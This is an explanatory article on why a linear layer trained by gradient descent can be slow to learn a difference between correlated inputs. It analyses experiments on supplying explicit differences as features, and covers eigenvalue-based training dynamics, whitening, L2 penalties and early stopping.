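# Why networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can fail to learn a simple difference of two inputs

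## How does a dense layer represent a weighted difference?

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to bring the outputs close to the right answers on a set of examples. Most networks consist of layers. The simplest kind is the dense layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, sometimes followed by a nonlinear function. A dense layer needs no separate operation for subtraction, because a weighted sum of two inputs is a difference when one weight is positive and the other is negative.

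So a dense layer can compute the difference between two inputs, but training may not make it do so. Engineers often calculate differences themselves and add them as extra inputs. This sometimes improves the network's performance, which is surprising because the network could have computed the same differences itself.

### A layer with two inputs

Suppose a dense layer with two outputs receives the inputs x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. The first output has weights (1, −0.5) and constant 0, so it computes 1·3 − 0.5·2 = 2. The second has weights (0.5, 0.5) and constant 1, so it computes 0.5·3 + 0.5·2 + 1 = 3.5. Both use the same arithmetic, and only the signs and sizes of the weights make the first a comparison and the second a kind of average. In general, the weights (a, −b), with a and b positive, give the weighted difference a·x1 − b·x2, and a = b = 1 gives the plain difference x1 − x2.

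Keras' *Dense layer* computes activation(dot(input, kernel) + bias), where the kernel is the table of weights, the bias is the constant and the activation is an optional nonlinear function. Without an activation the layer is linear, and by default Keras doesn't constrain the weights, so they can be negative. PyTorch's *Linear* is the same layer without the activation. Image recognition also uses weighted differences, in small grids of positive and negative weights that detect edges by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels. According to the textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*, people once designed these grids by hand, but training now finds most of them.

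Training finds the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the layer's error. Suppose the right answer is x1 − 0.5·x2 and both weights start at zero. The constant stays at zero to keep the arithmetic short. On the example (3, 2), the layer outputs 0 where the answer is 2, an error of −2. The loss, a measure of how wrong the layer is, is half the squared error, or 2. The half is there only to cancel the factor of 2 that comes from differentiating the square, as the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* explains. The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is the error times the inputs, (−6, −4). Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.05, the weights become (0.3, 0.2), the output rises to 1.3 and the loss falls to 0.245.

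That is progress, although the weight on x2 has increased when it should end at −0.5. The next example is (1, 4), whose answer is −1. The layer outputs 1.1, so the error is 2.1, the gradient is (2.1, 8.4), and the weights move to (0.195, −0.22). The weight on x2 became negative only after an example in which x2 was much larger than x1.

Plain gradient descent averages the gradient over all the training examples before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages it over a small random batch, which takes far less computation and gives the same gradient on average. SGD can easily learn a weighted difference. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch*, the target is 2·x1 − 3.4·x2 + 4.2 plus a little noise, and the two inputs are independent. SGD recovers both weights and the constant to within a thousandth after ten passes through 1,000 training examples,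 using batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.03.

### Why an explicit difference adds no new functions

Networks more often compare lists of numbers than single numbers. Let h1 and h2 be two such lists, or vectors, of equal length, each perhaps summarising a sentence. A dense layer that receives both gets them stacked into one long vector, [h1; h2], and its table of weights splits into a block for each, [W1, W2]. Suppose somebody computes h1 − h2 first and gives only that to a linear layer with weights W0. Multiplying out gives

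W0(h1 − h2) = W0·h1 − W0·h2 = [W0, −W0][h1; h2].

The right-hand side is an ordinary dense layer on the stacked vector, with a second block of weights that is the negative of the first. A dense layer on the stacked vector can therefore compute anything that a dense layer on the difference can. But a layer that receives only h1 − h2 has half as many weights and cannot, for instance, output h1.

The more usual design supplies the explicit difference alongside the originals, which adds a third block W3. That adds no functions either, since

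[W1, W2, W3][h1; h2; h1 − h2] = [W1 + W3, W2 − W3][h1; h2].

Any nonlinear function after the layer receives the same sums in both designs, so it does not affect the argument. Fleuret, in the lecture slides *Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, makes the general point that stacking linear steps, with or without constants, gives a single such step "with a peculiar parametrization". The two designs express the same functions through different weights, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, state the block identity and conclude that supplying the difference does not change the model's capacity, though they also found that it raised their network's accuracy.

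### Comparisons that need a nonlinear step

All this applies to the signed linear difference. Several other comparisons look similar, but a single linear layer cannot compute them. Checking their totals over two pairs of points shows which ones. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) form one pair, and (1, 2) and (2, 1) form the other. In each pair, x1 sums to 3 and so does x2, so any weighted sum plus a constant must have the same total over both pairs.

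| Function | Total over (1, 1) and (2, 2) | Total over (1, 2) and (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0 | 0 |
| x1 − 0.5·x2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Absolute difference | 0 | 2 |
| Product | 5 | 4 |
| Ratio x1/x2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Equality test (1 if equal, 0 if not) | 2 | 0 |

A network can compute the absolute difference with only one nonlinear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The absolute difference is ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). Each unit computes a plain difference first, so a network that cannot learn the difference will not learn the absolute difference this way.

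A linear layer with a yes-or-no threshold on its output cannot compute the equality test. University notes on *The XOR Problem* list 16 possible functions that take two bits and output one. This layer can compute 14 of them. The exceptions are XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ, and its opposite XNOR, which is the equality test.

Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, tested several such functions on a network with five hidden layers (layers between input and output) of ReLU units. Trained by SGD, the network learned x1 − x2 but failed on x1/x2 and on the ratio of two differences. However, the standard for success was in effect looser for x1 − x2 than for x1/x2. Heaton kept the best of five runs and counted a mean squared error up to 0.05 as success. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 has a variance of about 0.17, so a network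 could pass while leaving nearly a third of the variation unexplained. With x2 kept at 0.1 or above, x1/x2 has a variance of about 1.7, so a network could leave only 3% of the variation unexplained and still pass.

Despite the failure on the ratio, networks can approximate it as closely as desired on that range. The ratio is continuous there, and universal approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough network with one hidden layer can do this for any continuous function on a bounded region. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews these theorems.

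### What "fails to learn" can mean

A function is representable if some setting of the weights computes it. The learned function is the one that the weights compute when training stops. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) warns, about its own existence proofs, that the functions a network can learn from a given starting point are typically fewer than those it can express. The gap can be enormous. Parity, the question whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, needs only a network whose size grows in proportion to the string. Yet *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn every function in the parity family in polynomially many steps. (The proof covers gradient descent on all the data at once, and leaves SGD aside.)

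When a single linear layer is trained to compute a weighted difference, the loss is a convex function of the weights, so it has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Training can still miss the weighted difference, and "fails to learn" covers at least four different situations.

Training may stop too soon. When the textbook run above used a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.03, ten passes reduced the loss from about 16.6 to between 2 and 3, though it could have reached 0.00005. The examples were as informative as before and the weights were moving in the right direction, so more steps would have fixed the problem.

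The training examples may also not determine the weights. Suppose x2 equals x1 in every example. The target x1 − 0.5·x2 then equals 0.5·x1, and any two weights that add up to 0.5 fit perfectly, so (0.25, 0.25) and (100, −99.5) fit as well as (1, −0.5). Longer training doesn't resolve this because, as Dive into Deep Learning states, linearly dependent inputs leave infinitely many weight vectors with the same lowest loss.

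When several solutions fit the examples, the learner may reach one other than the difference. Gradient descent from zero moves both weights by equal amounts here, because each step is proportional to the error times the inputs, and the inputs are equal. It arrives at (0.25, 0.25), which gives half the average of the two inputs without any subtraction. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one fitting function over the others. The examples don't determine a unique answer, so a learner with a different inductive bias could have picked (1, −0.5) from the same data.

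A network can be correct on every training example and wrong on new ones. If every training pair has equal inputs, a layer that computes 0.25a − 0.25b fits them all, because both its output and the true difference are 0. It is also correct on any new pair of equal inputs, so a test that used only such pairs would give it a perfect score. For the pair (2, 0), however, it gives 0.5 instead of 2.

A single run can have several of these problems at once, and a poor score does not show which. They also need different remedies, such as more steps when training stopped too early, or different examples when the data fit more than one answer.

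Learning theory has its own way of dividing up error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the expected loss on new examples, subtract the loss of the best possible predictor, and split the excess into a sum of three parts:

- Approximation error is how far the best function in the family that the network can represent falls short of the best function of any kind.
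- Estimation error is the further loss from picking the function that does best on a finite sample, when another function in the family would do best on average over all cases.
- Optimisation error is what the training procedure adds by stopping before it reaches the function that does best on the sample.

Jiao and colleagues divide the error in nearly the same way. They call estimation error "statistical error" and measure optimisation error by the loss on the training examples, whereas Bottou and Bousquet measure its effect on new examples.

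If the target is a weighted difference, a dense layer has zero approximation error, and by the block identity this is true with or without the explicit difference as an input. Any benefit from supplying the difference must therefore come from something other than lower approximation error. Stopping training too soon causes optimisation error. If the examples fail to determine the weights only because the sample is small, the resulting error is estimation error. But if x1 equals x2 in every case that will ever occur, the weights (0.25, 0.25) predict perfectly and all three errors are zero, even though the layer has not learned the difference.

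Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that a single function does best on the sample, so their sum has no term for a learner's choice among several that fit equally well. They also assume that training examples and new examples come from the same distribution, so the sum does not cover a network trained on equal pairs and then given (2, 0). Of the four failures, only stopping too soon has its own term in the sum, and the other three can all occur when every term is zero.

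### A running example

A small case with exact numbers makes the slow kind of failure easier to study. Let x1 and x2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99 between them, and let the target be x1 − 0.5·x2 with no noise. One linear layer with weights w1 and w2 and no constant has to learn it, starting from zero. Its error on an example is (w1 − 1)·x1 + (w2 + 0.5)·x2. Squaring this, averaging over the distribution of the inputs and halving gives the loss:

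L = ½[(w1 − 1)² + (w2 + 0.5)² + 1.98·(w1 − 1)(w2 + 0.5)].

At the starting weights the loss is 0.13. It is zero at (1, −0.5) and nowhere else.

The only substantive change from the textbook run is that the correlation between the two inputs is 0.99 instead of zero, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The sum x1 + x2 has a standard deviation of about 2, while the difference x1 − x2 has one of about 0.14. The common direction is the weight direction (1, 1), which produces the sum, and the difference direction is (1, −1), which produces the difference.

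The loss in this example averages over the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error. Its minimum is also unique, so no other weights fit as well. If training misses the weights (1, −0.5), the only possible reason is that it did not reach the minimum in the steps it had.

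## Does supplying the difference directly improve trained networks?

Supplying the difference sometimes helps, usually by a small amount. A fair test must feed the signed difference h1 − h2 into a linear step, because the network can then compute the same functions with or without the difference. In two experiments of this kind, supplying the difference raised test accuracy by 2.3 and 0.5 percentage points. Many other reported gains come from absolute differences, products or ratios, which can let a layer compute functions it couldn't before.

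### The experiment on sentence pairs

The gain of 2.3 points comes from Mou and colleagues, who used the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Each example is a pair of sentences, and the network must predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, a sentence about two men racing on bicycles implies that people are riding bikes. The dataset has 550,000 pairs for training, 10,000 for choosing settings (validation) and 10,000 for testing.

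Their network turns each sentence into a vector of 300 numbers by combining each word with the words that depend on it grammatically. Both sentences go through the same weights, which gives the vectors h1 and h2. A final softmax layer takes weighted sums of these and converts them into probabilities for the three answers. This layer has 1,800 weights when its inputs are h1 and h2, and including their difference as a third input adds another 900.

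Mou and colleagues trained the whole network by SGD with batches of 50 and a learning rate that started at 1 and decayed. They also used two forms of regularisation to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely. They added an L2 penalty to the loss, equal to 0.0003 times the sum of squared weights, and used dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training.

They tried six inputs to the final layer. The product in the table multiplies each entry of h1 by the matching entry of h2.

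| Input to the final layer | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| Difference | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| h1 and h2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| h1, h2 and product | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| h1, h2 and difference | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| h1, h2, difference and product | 82.4 | 82.1 |

Adding the difference to h1 and h2 raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 81.6%, but validation accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. When the inputs already included the product, adding the difference raised test accuracy by 1.4 points and validation accuracy by 0.8. The difference alone did as well on the test set as h1 and h2 together, even though it limits the layer to fewer functions.

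With 10,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the random choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain a gain of 2.3 points, though it could explain the 0.9-point gain on the validation set. Accuracy also varies with the starting weights and the order of the batches. Mou and colleagues give one accuracy for each design, with no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unclear how much the 2.3-point gain would change if they trained both networks again.

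### Did the difference make optimisation easier?

Mou and colleagues conclude from the gain that "optimization differs, despite the same model capacity". The block identity proves that the capacity is the same. A difference in optimization is plausible, but their results don't establish it.

Supplying the difference may help because it speeds up optimisation. If the network without the difference was still improving when training ended, its training loss would have been higher and more steps would have helped. The L2 penalty is another possible reason. When the difference is an input, the network can make the same comparison with smaller weights, so the penalty discourages that comparison less. Training minimises the error plus the penalty, and this sum has different minima for the two designs, so even a perfect optimiser could return a different function for each.

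Dropout might also matter, depending on where they applied it. If it zeroes an entry of h1 but leaves the matching entry of h2, a layer that subtracts through its weights gets only the h2 part, whereas a difference computed before the dropout is still correct. They plot the effect of the dropout rate only for the network with all the features. If they chose the rate that suited this network and used it for all six designs, the comparison favoured the network with the difference.

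Training losses would narrow this down, but the paper reports only validation and test accuracy. The later *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) lists a training accuracy of 83.3% for the network with all the features. Its test accuracy was 82.1%, so it made nearly as many mistakes on its training examples as on new ones. The paper gives no training accuracy for the network that received only h1 and h2. If that was also about 83%, the network's problem was generalising to new pairs. If it was closer to 80%, the network had failed to fit the training data, which slow optimisation or heavy regularisation could cause. Training both designs without a penalty or dropout, until the loss stopped falling, would distinguish between these two causes.

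The result is also hard to interpret because training adjusts the network that produces the sentence vectors. Supplying the difference changes the gradients that reach this network, so it may have learned better vectors for the final layer. The final layer that wasn't given the difference may even have learned to subtract. It would help to know whether its two blocks of weights were close to negatives of each other, but the paper doesn't report the weights.

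### Other tests of the signed difference

Chen and colleagues used the same features in a more accurate network for SNLI. The network compares the sentences word by word. For each word in one sentence, it forms a weighted mix of the related words in the other, then passes the word's vector, the mix, their signed difference and their product to a dense layer with ReLU units. Removing the difference and the product lowered test accuracy from 88.0% to 87.0%, a statistically significant drop at the 99% level.

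Training accuracy also fell, from 92.6% to 91.5%, so the features seem to have helped the network fit its training examples, with little effect on how well it generalised. But Chen and colleagues removed the product along with the difference, so the drop is not good evidence that the difference itself made optimisation easier. In the experiment by Mou and colleagues, adding the product alone to h1 and h2 raised test accuracy by 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues also trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, so their result does not show what plain SGD would do.

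A cleaner comparison comes from a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (2018) represents each shape as 1,024 points on its surface and compares every point with its 20 nearest neighbours. The first dense layer receives the coordinates of the point and a neighbour, (x_i, x_j), in one design and (x_i, x_i − x_j) in the other. Because the difference replaces the neighbour's coordinates, the two designs have the same number of weights and can compute the same functions. Weights A and B on x_i and x_i − x_j give the same result as weights A + B and −B on x_i and x_j.

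The networks were trained by SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. The design with the difference classified 92.2% of the 2,468 test shapes correctly, against 91.7% for the design without it, a gain of about 12 shapes. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.55 points, and there is only one figure per design, so the gain could be due to chance.

The gain was small even though close neighbours have nearly equal coordinates, much like the strongly correlated inputs of the running example. If training without the explicit difference was harder here, it reduced the network's accuracy only slightly.

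### Absolute differences add new functions

Later work on sentence pairs often replaced the signed difference with the absolute difference |u − v|, where u and v are the two sentence vectors. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained a system called InferSent on SNLI by SGD. Its classifier receives u, v, |u − v| and the product of u and v. They compared seven ways of producing the sentence vectors but used these features every time, so the comparison does not measure what the absolute difference contributes.

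InferSent's classifier has one hidden layer of 512 units, while its best sentence vectors have 4,096 entries. Computing every absolute difference exactly would take two ReLU units per entry, or 8,192 in all. Supplying these differences therefore gives the classifier features that its hidden layer is too small to compute exactly.

In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured how much the absolute difference contributes. They took BERT, a language network already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on SNLI and a similar dataset, feeding some combination of u, v, |u − v| and the product to a linear layer with softmax. They then discarded that layer and tested the sentence vectors on a different task. They scored the vectors by the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the vectors' similarity and people's ratings of how similar the sentences were.

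| Input to the classifier during training | Score |
|---|---|
| u and v | 66.04 |
| Absolute difference | 69.78 |
| Product | 70.54 |
| u, v and product | 77.44 |
| Absolute difference and product | 78.37 |
| u, v and absolute difference | 80.78 |
| u, v, absolute difference and product | 80.44 |

Each score is an average over ten runs with different random seeds. Supplying the absolute difference along with u and v raised the score by 14.7 points, far more than any gain from the signed difference. But this increase is not evidence about why training fails to find functions that a layer can represent, because no linear layer can compute |u − v| from u and v.

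The original classifier is also badly suited to this test. With only u and v as inputs, each of its three weighted sums adds a term that depends only on u to a term that depends only on v. A given change in v shifts each sum by the same amount whatever u is, so the classifier cannot measure whether the two vectors are close. Training then does little to push similar sentences near each other, which is what raises the test score. With |u − v| as an input, the classifier can use closeness directly. The signed difference u − v would not have fixed this, since it leaves the sums in the same form, but Reimers and Gurevych did not include it among their seven combinations.

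### Differences in tables of data

People who work with tables of data often compute new columns from existing ones, a practice called feature engineering. Heaton reasoned that a model doesn't need to be given a feature it can learn to compute itself. To find out which features a model can learn, he generated ten datasets in which the target was the feature itself. His network had hidden layers of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 units, and he trained it by SGD with a learning rate of 0.00001 and momentum of 0.9. He used the same settings for every feature and spent little time tuning them.

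By this test, networks need to be given ratios but not differences. Two methods based on decision trees learned the ratio to the same standard, so it was possible to learn. However, the difference was tested under easy conditions, with two independent inputs, no irrelevant inputs, and nothing else for the network to learn.

Heaton's loose standard for success, an error of up to 0.05, would also have been useless for strongly correlated inputs. If his two inputs had kept their range but had a correlation of 0.99, their difference would have had a variance of only about 0.0017, so a network that always output zero would have passed.

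Designers of newer systems also treat ratios as harder than differences. *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically adds engineered columns to a table. The program tries division first, then multiplication, and leaves subtraction and addition for last because even a linear model can approximate them. *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (2026) builds the reciprocals of the inputs into a network so that engineers need not supply every useful ratio. It adds no such component for differences, which the network's weighted sums can already express.

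*Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) reports that Airbnb's engineers had supplied ratios, averages and other combinations of inputs to a system of decision trees. When they moved to a neural network, they focused instead on giving the raw inputs suitable properties, so that the network could compute these combinations itself.

TabPrep's features improved several kinds of model on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. With these features, TabM, a neural network for tables, outperformed the ordinary TabM in 82% of comparisons. But TabPrep adds up to 2,000 arithmetic columns along with features based on categories, and the main results do not isolate the effect of the differences. TabPrep adds quotients before differences, so a table with many columns may get few differences or none. A linear model gained even more than TabM, improving in 97% of comparisons, although signed differences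 of its existing columns could not have enabled it to represent any new functions.

Some of TabPrep's other features are more complicated differences. One is a number minus the average for its category, such as a house's price minus the average price in its town. The average is not a column in the original table, so a network would have to compute it before subtracting. A gain from this feature would therefore not show that the subtraction itself was hard to learn.

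The gains also depended on using TabPrep selectively. Tschalzev and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each model, used TabPrep in a quarter of them, and chose among them using validation results. When they used TabPrep in every configuration, TabM with it did not always beat TabM without it. They suggest that neural networks are worse than decision trees at ignoring unhelpful columns, which would make adding thousands of columns risky.

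Other recent results range from small gains to none. *TabDAG* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to find useful features, improved on the raw columns in 26 of 30 cases. The typical gain was about two thirds of the smallest gap counted as a real difference, or about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on two-class problems. These features were not limited to differences either.

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tested 26 ways of changing the inputs to successive versions of two systems, TabPFN and TabICL. When they chose the most helpful change for each dataset, the median gain in classification fell from 1.21 points on the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) with the first version of TabPFN to 0.25 with the third. The typical change never helped, and in the newest versions of both systems, features that combined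 columns had a median effect of zero on classification and slightly below zero on predicting numbers.

Judging a feature by removing it can be misleading. On a dataset about the noise made by aircraft wings, TabPrep's arithmetic features only made up for harm done by the rest of TabPrep. The newest TabPFN had an error of 1.01 with the raw columns alone, 1.50 with all of TabPrep's features except the arithmetic ones, and 1.02 with all of them. Comparing only the last two errors makes the arithmetic features seem to cut the error by a third.

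These null results are weak evidence about SGD on a new table. TabPFN and TabICL learn from many other tables in advance, then take the new table's training rows as input without changing their weights. They may have learned to compare columns during that earlier training, in which case supplying the difference would add little.

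## Why can a single linear layer be slow to find a difference?

A linear layer trained by gradient descent learns a combination of its inputs faster if that combination varies more in the training data. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, their sum varies a lot and their difference hardly varies. The layer can then learn the sum in a few steps but need hundreds or thousands more to learn the difference.

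Correlated inputs stretch the loss surface into a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. Gradient descent reaches the floor quickly, then moves slowly along it towards the minimum. Local minima are not the cause, because the loss is convex.

### Each direction has its own speed

Let w be the layer's weights and w* the weights that give the target exactly, which are (1, −0.5) in the running example. On an input x, the layer's error is (w − w*)·x, and the gradient is this error times x. Averaging over all inputs gives Σ(w − w*), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. (This assumes that the inputs have mean 0, as they do in the example.) One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is therefore

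w ← w − ηΣ(w − w*).

Subtracting w* from both sides shows that each step multiplies the weight error, w − w*, by the matrix I − ηΣ, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ scales by a factor λ, its eigenvalue, without turning it. Each step multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value. The eigenvalue is also the variance of the inputs along that direction, so when a combination of inputs varies little, λ is small and the error shrinks slowly.

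Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, used this result to work out how long a single linear unit takes to train. The learning rate η must be below 2/λ for every eigenvalue λ, because otherwise the error in that direction doesn't shrink. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how long training takes at that rate. With η = 1/λmax, the error that shrinks most slowly falls to 37% of its starting value in about λmax/λmin steps, a ratio called the condition number.

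### The running example, solved

In the running example both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so Σ has rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). Multiplying it by the common direction (1, 1) gives (1.99, 1.99), and multiplying it by the difference direction (1, −1) gives (0.01, −0.01). These two directions are the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, and the condition number is 199. The target weights are a mixture of both:

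(1, −0.5) = 0.25·(1, 1) + 0.75·(1, −1).

With η = 0.5, each step multiplies the error in the common direction by 1 − 0.5·1.99 = 0.005, and the error in the difference direction by 1 − 0.5·0.01 = 0.995. Starting from zero, the weights after t steps are

w1 = 0.25·(1 − 0.005^t) + 0.75·(1 − 0.995^t)

w2 = 0.25·(1 − 0.005^t) − 0.75·(1 − 0.995^t).

| Steps | w1 | w2 | Share of the target's variance explained |
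|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 95.7% |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.213 | 96.1% |
| 81 | 0.500 | −0.0003 | 98.1% |
| 500 | 0.939 | −0.439 | 99.97% |
| 919 | 0.993 | −0.493 | over 99.99% |

The first step takes the weights almost to (0.25, 0.25) and reduces the loss from 0.13 to 0.0056. Training would end here if it were set to stop once the loss had fallen by 95%. The layer now explains about 96% of the target's variance, but it adds the second input instead of subtracting it. The weight on x2 turns negative only after 81 steps, and the error in the difference direction takes about 920 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

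The layer scores so well without subtracting because the target equals 0.25·(x1 + x2) + 0.75·(x1 − x2). The sum term has a variance of 0.249, while the difference term has a variance of only 0.011, even though its coefficient is three times as large. Because the difference varies little, it is slow to learn and contributes little to the loss.

The wrong sign comes from the correlation between the inputs. When the weights start at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to its input's covariance with the target, which is 0.505 for x1 and 0.49 for x2. Alone, x2 predicts the target well, with a correlation of 0.96, because it rises whenever x1 does. A negative weight on x2 reduces the error only once the weight on x1 is large enough. Adding a second linear layer doesn't prevent this problem. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) shows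 that when two-layer linear networks start with small weights, those weights also grow first in the direction of these covariances.

A higher learning rate doesn't help much, because training is unstable above 2/1.99, or about 1.005. At η = 1 the difference error shrinks by 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value, half as many as before. But the common error, which used to shrink quickly, now also shrinks by only 1% per step and changes sign each time.

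Stronger correlation between the inputs makes learning the difference even slower. With a correlation of 0.999, the eigenvalues are 1.999 and 0.001. After one step at η = 0.5, the layer explains 99.6% of the variance. But the weight on x2 turns negative only after 811 steps, and the difference error takes about 9,200 steps to reach 1%. Each tenfold cut in the variance of the difference multiplies the number of steps needed by about ten.

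Such a delay can matter a great deal when the test examples are harder than the training examples. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, analysed a linear classifier with two uncorrelated features, one with variance 1 and the other a tiny variance ε. The correct answer depends only on the first feature. The training examples lie far from the boundary between the two classes, while the test examples lie close to it. Gradient descent soon classifies all the training examples correctly. But if the weight on the second feature starts out large, the classifier gets every test example wrong for on the order of 1/ε steps.

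In their example, small starting weights reduce the delay to order log(1/ε), because the correct weight on the slow feature is zero and a small weight is already nearly right. Starting small doesn't remove the delay for a weighted difference. In the running example, the weights start at zero and still have to move the full 0.75 along the slow direction.

### Standardising is not enough

People often standardise inputs before training by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes some causes of slow training. Le Cun and colleagues showed that inputs with the same non-zero mean add a large eigenvalue in the common direction. If both inputs in the running example had mean 3, the common eigenvalue would rise from 1.99 to 19.99 while the difference eigenvalue stayed at 0.01. The highest usable learning rate would fall to about a tenth of its value, so learning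 the difference would take about ten times as many steps. Subtracting the means would remove this added slowdown.

However, standardising the inputs in the running example changes nothing, because they already have mean 0 and variance 1. Learning is slow only because the inputs are correlated.

Removing the correlation isn't enough either. Replacing the inputs with (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2 makes them uncorrelated, but their variances are 1.99 and 0.01, so the eigenvalues are the same as before. Gradient descent takes the same path, described in different coordinates. Offergeld and Ahmad (2024) make the general point in *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* that the inputs need to be uncorrelated and have equal variances.

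Whitening achieves both. Dividing the two new inputs by their standard deviations gives each a variance of 1, so all the eigenvalues are 1. With η = 0.5, each step halves the error in every direction, so seven steps bring it below 1%. Seven steps are still enough with a correlation of 0.999, because whitening removes the dependence on the correlation.

Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of Σ has the same effect without changing the inputs. The update becomes w ← w − η(w − w*), and the error shrinks equally fast in all directions. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob apply this to their classifier and show that the delay no longer depends on ε. Adam and several other optimisers also rescale the gradient, though in different ways.

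Slow directions can also arise by chance when the training set is small. Le Cun and colleagues derived the range of eigenvalues for a large number of independent inputs. By their formula, 120 examples with 100 inputs each give a condition number of about 480, more than twice that of the running example, while 400 examples give 9. In simulations with 100 inputs, a linear unit took longest to train when it had as many examples as inputs.

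In a deep network, each layer's inputs come from the layer before it, and the correlations between these inputs change during training. Offergeld and Ahmad therefore gave each layer an extra matrix that learns to whiten its inputs. Whenever this matrix changes, they adjust the layer's own weights to compensate, so that the network still computes the same function.

They tested whitening on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. In small convolutional networks, it helped least with ordinary backpropagation and most with feedback alignment, a cruder method that sends errors backwards through random weights. They also tried it in a larger network, ResNet-18, trained with predictive coding, another alternative to backpropagation. Whitening raised that network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.5% to 71.3%, close to the 71.5% that backpropagation reached without whitening.

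These experiments suggest that correlated inputs slow down training in real networks, but they measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the networks had trouble learning differences in particular. Whitening a layer with 1,000 inputs also requires an extra matrix of a million numbers.

### Early stopping and L2 penalties

An L2 penalty causes a different problem from slow training, because it moves the minimum. Suppose we add a penalty of strength 0.01 to the running example, so that training minimises L + ½·0.01·(w1² + w2²). At the new minimum, the layer keeps a fraction λ/(λ + 0.01) of the target's component in each direction, where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. This fraction is 99.5% in the common direction but only 50% in the difference direction, where the eigenvalue is also 0.01. The weights are then about (0.62, −0.13) instead of (1, −0.5).

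More training would not correct this, because the penalty makes the weights converge to the wrong values. They converge about twice as fast in the slow direction, where the penalty raises the curvature from 0.01 to 0.02. With a correlation of 0.999, the same penalty leaves only 9% of the difference component, and the weight on x2 finishes training at about 0.18, which has the wrong sign.

Stopping training early has an effect similar to that of the penalty. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two for gradient descent with very small steps. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, training has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−tλ) of each component. This fraction is smallest where the inputs vary least, as is the fraction that a penalty leaves.

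They match the two by setting t to 1 divided by the penalty. A penalty of 0.01 then corresponds to t = 100, or 200 steps at η = 0.5. After 200 steps, training has learned 63% of the difference component, while the solution with the penalty retains 50% of it. They prove that, under this rule, early stopping has an expected squared error in the weights at most 1.69 times that of the penalty.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that matching the penalty exactly requires a different stopping time for each direction. In the running example, training would have to stop after one step in the common direction and after about 138 steps in the difference direction.

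Both methods can help when the data are noisy. Suppose the answers in the running example contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the layer has only 20 training examples. If the sample has about the same eigenvalues as the full distribution, the formula of Ali and colleagues gives the expected squared error in the difference direction. The error is 1.125 if the layer learns nothing about the difference. It is 1.25 if the layer trains until it fits the sample as closely as it can, because it then also fits the noise. Stopping after about 128 steps gives an error of 0.59. With 2,000 examples, full training would reduce the error to 0.0125, and stopping early would do more harm than good.

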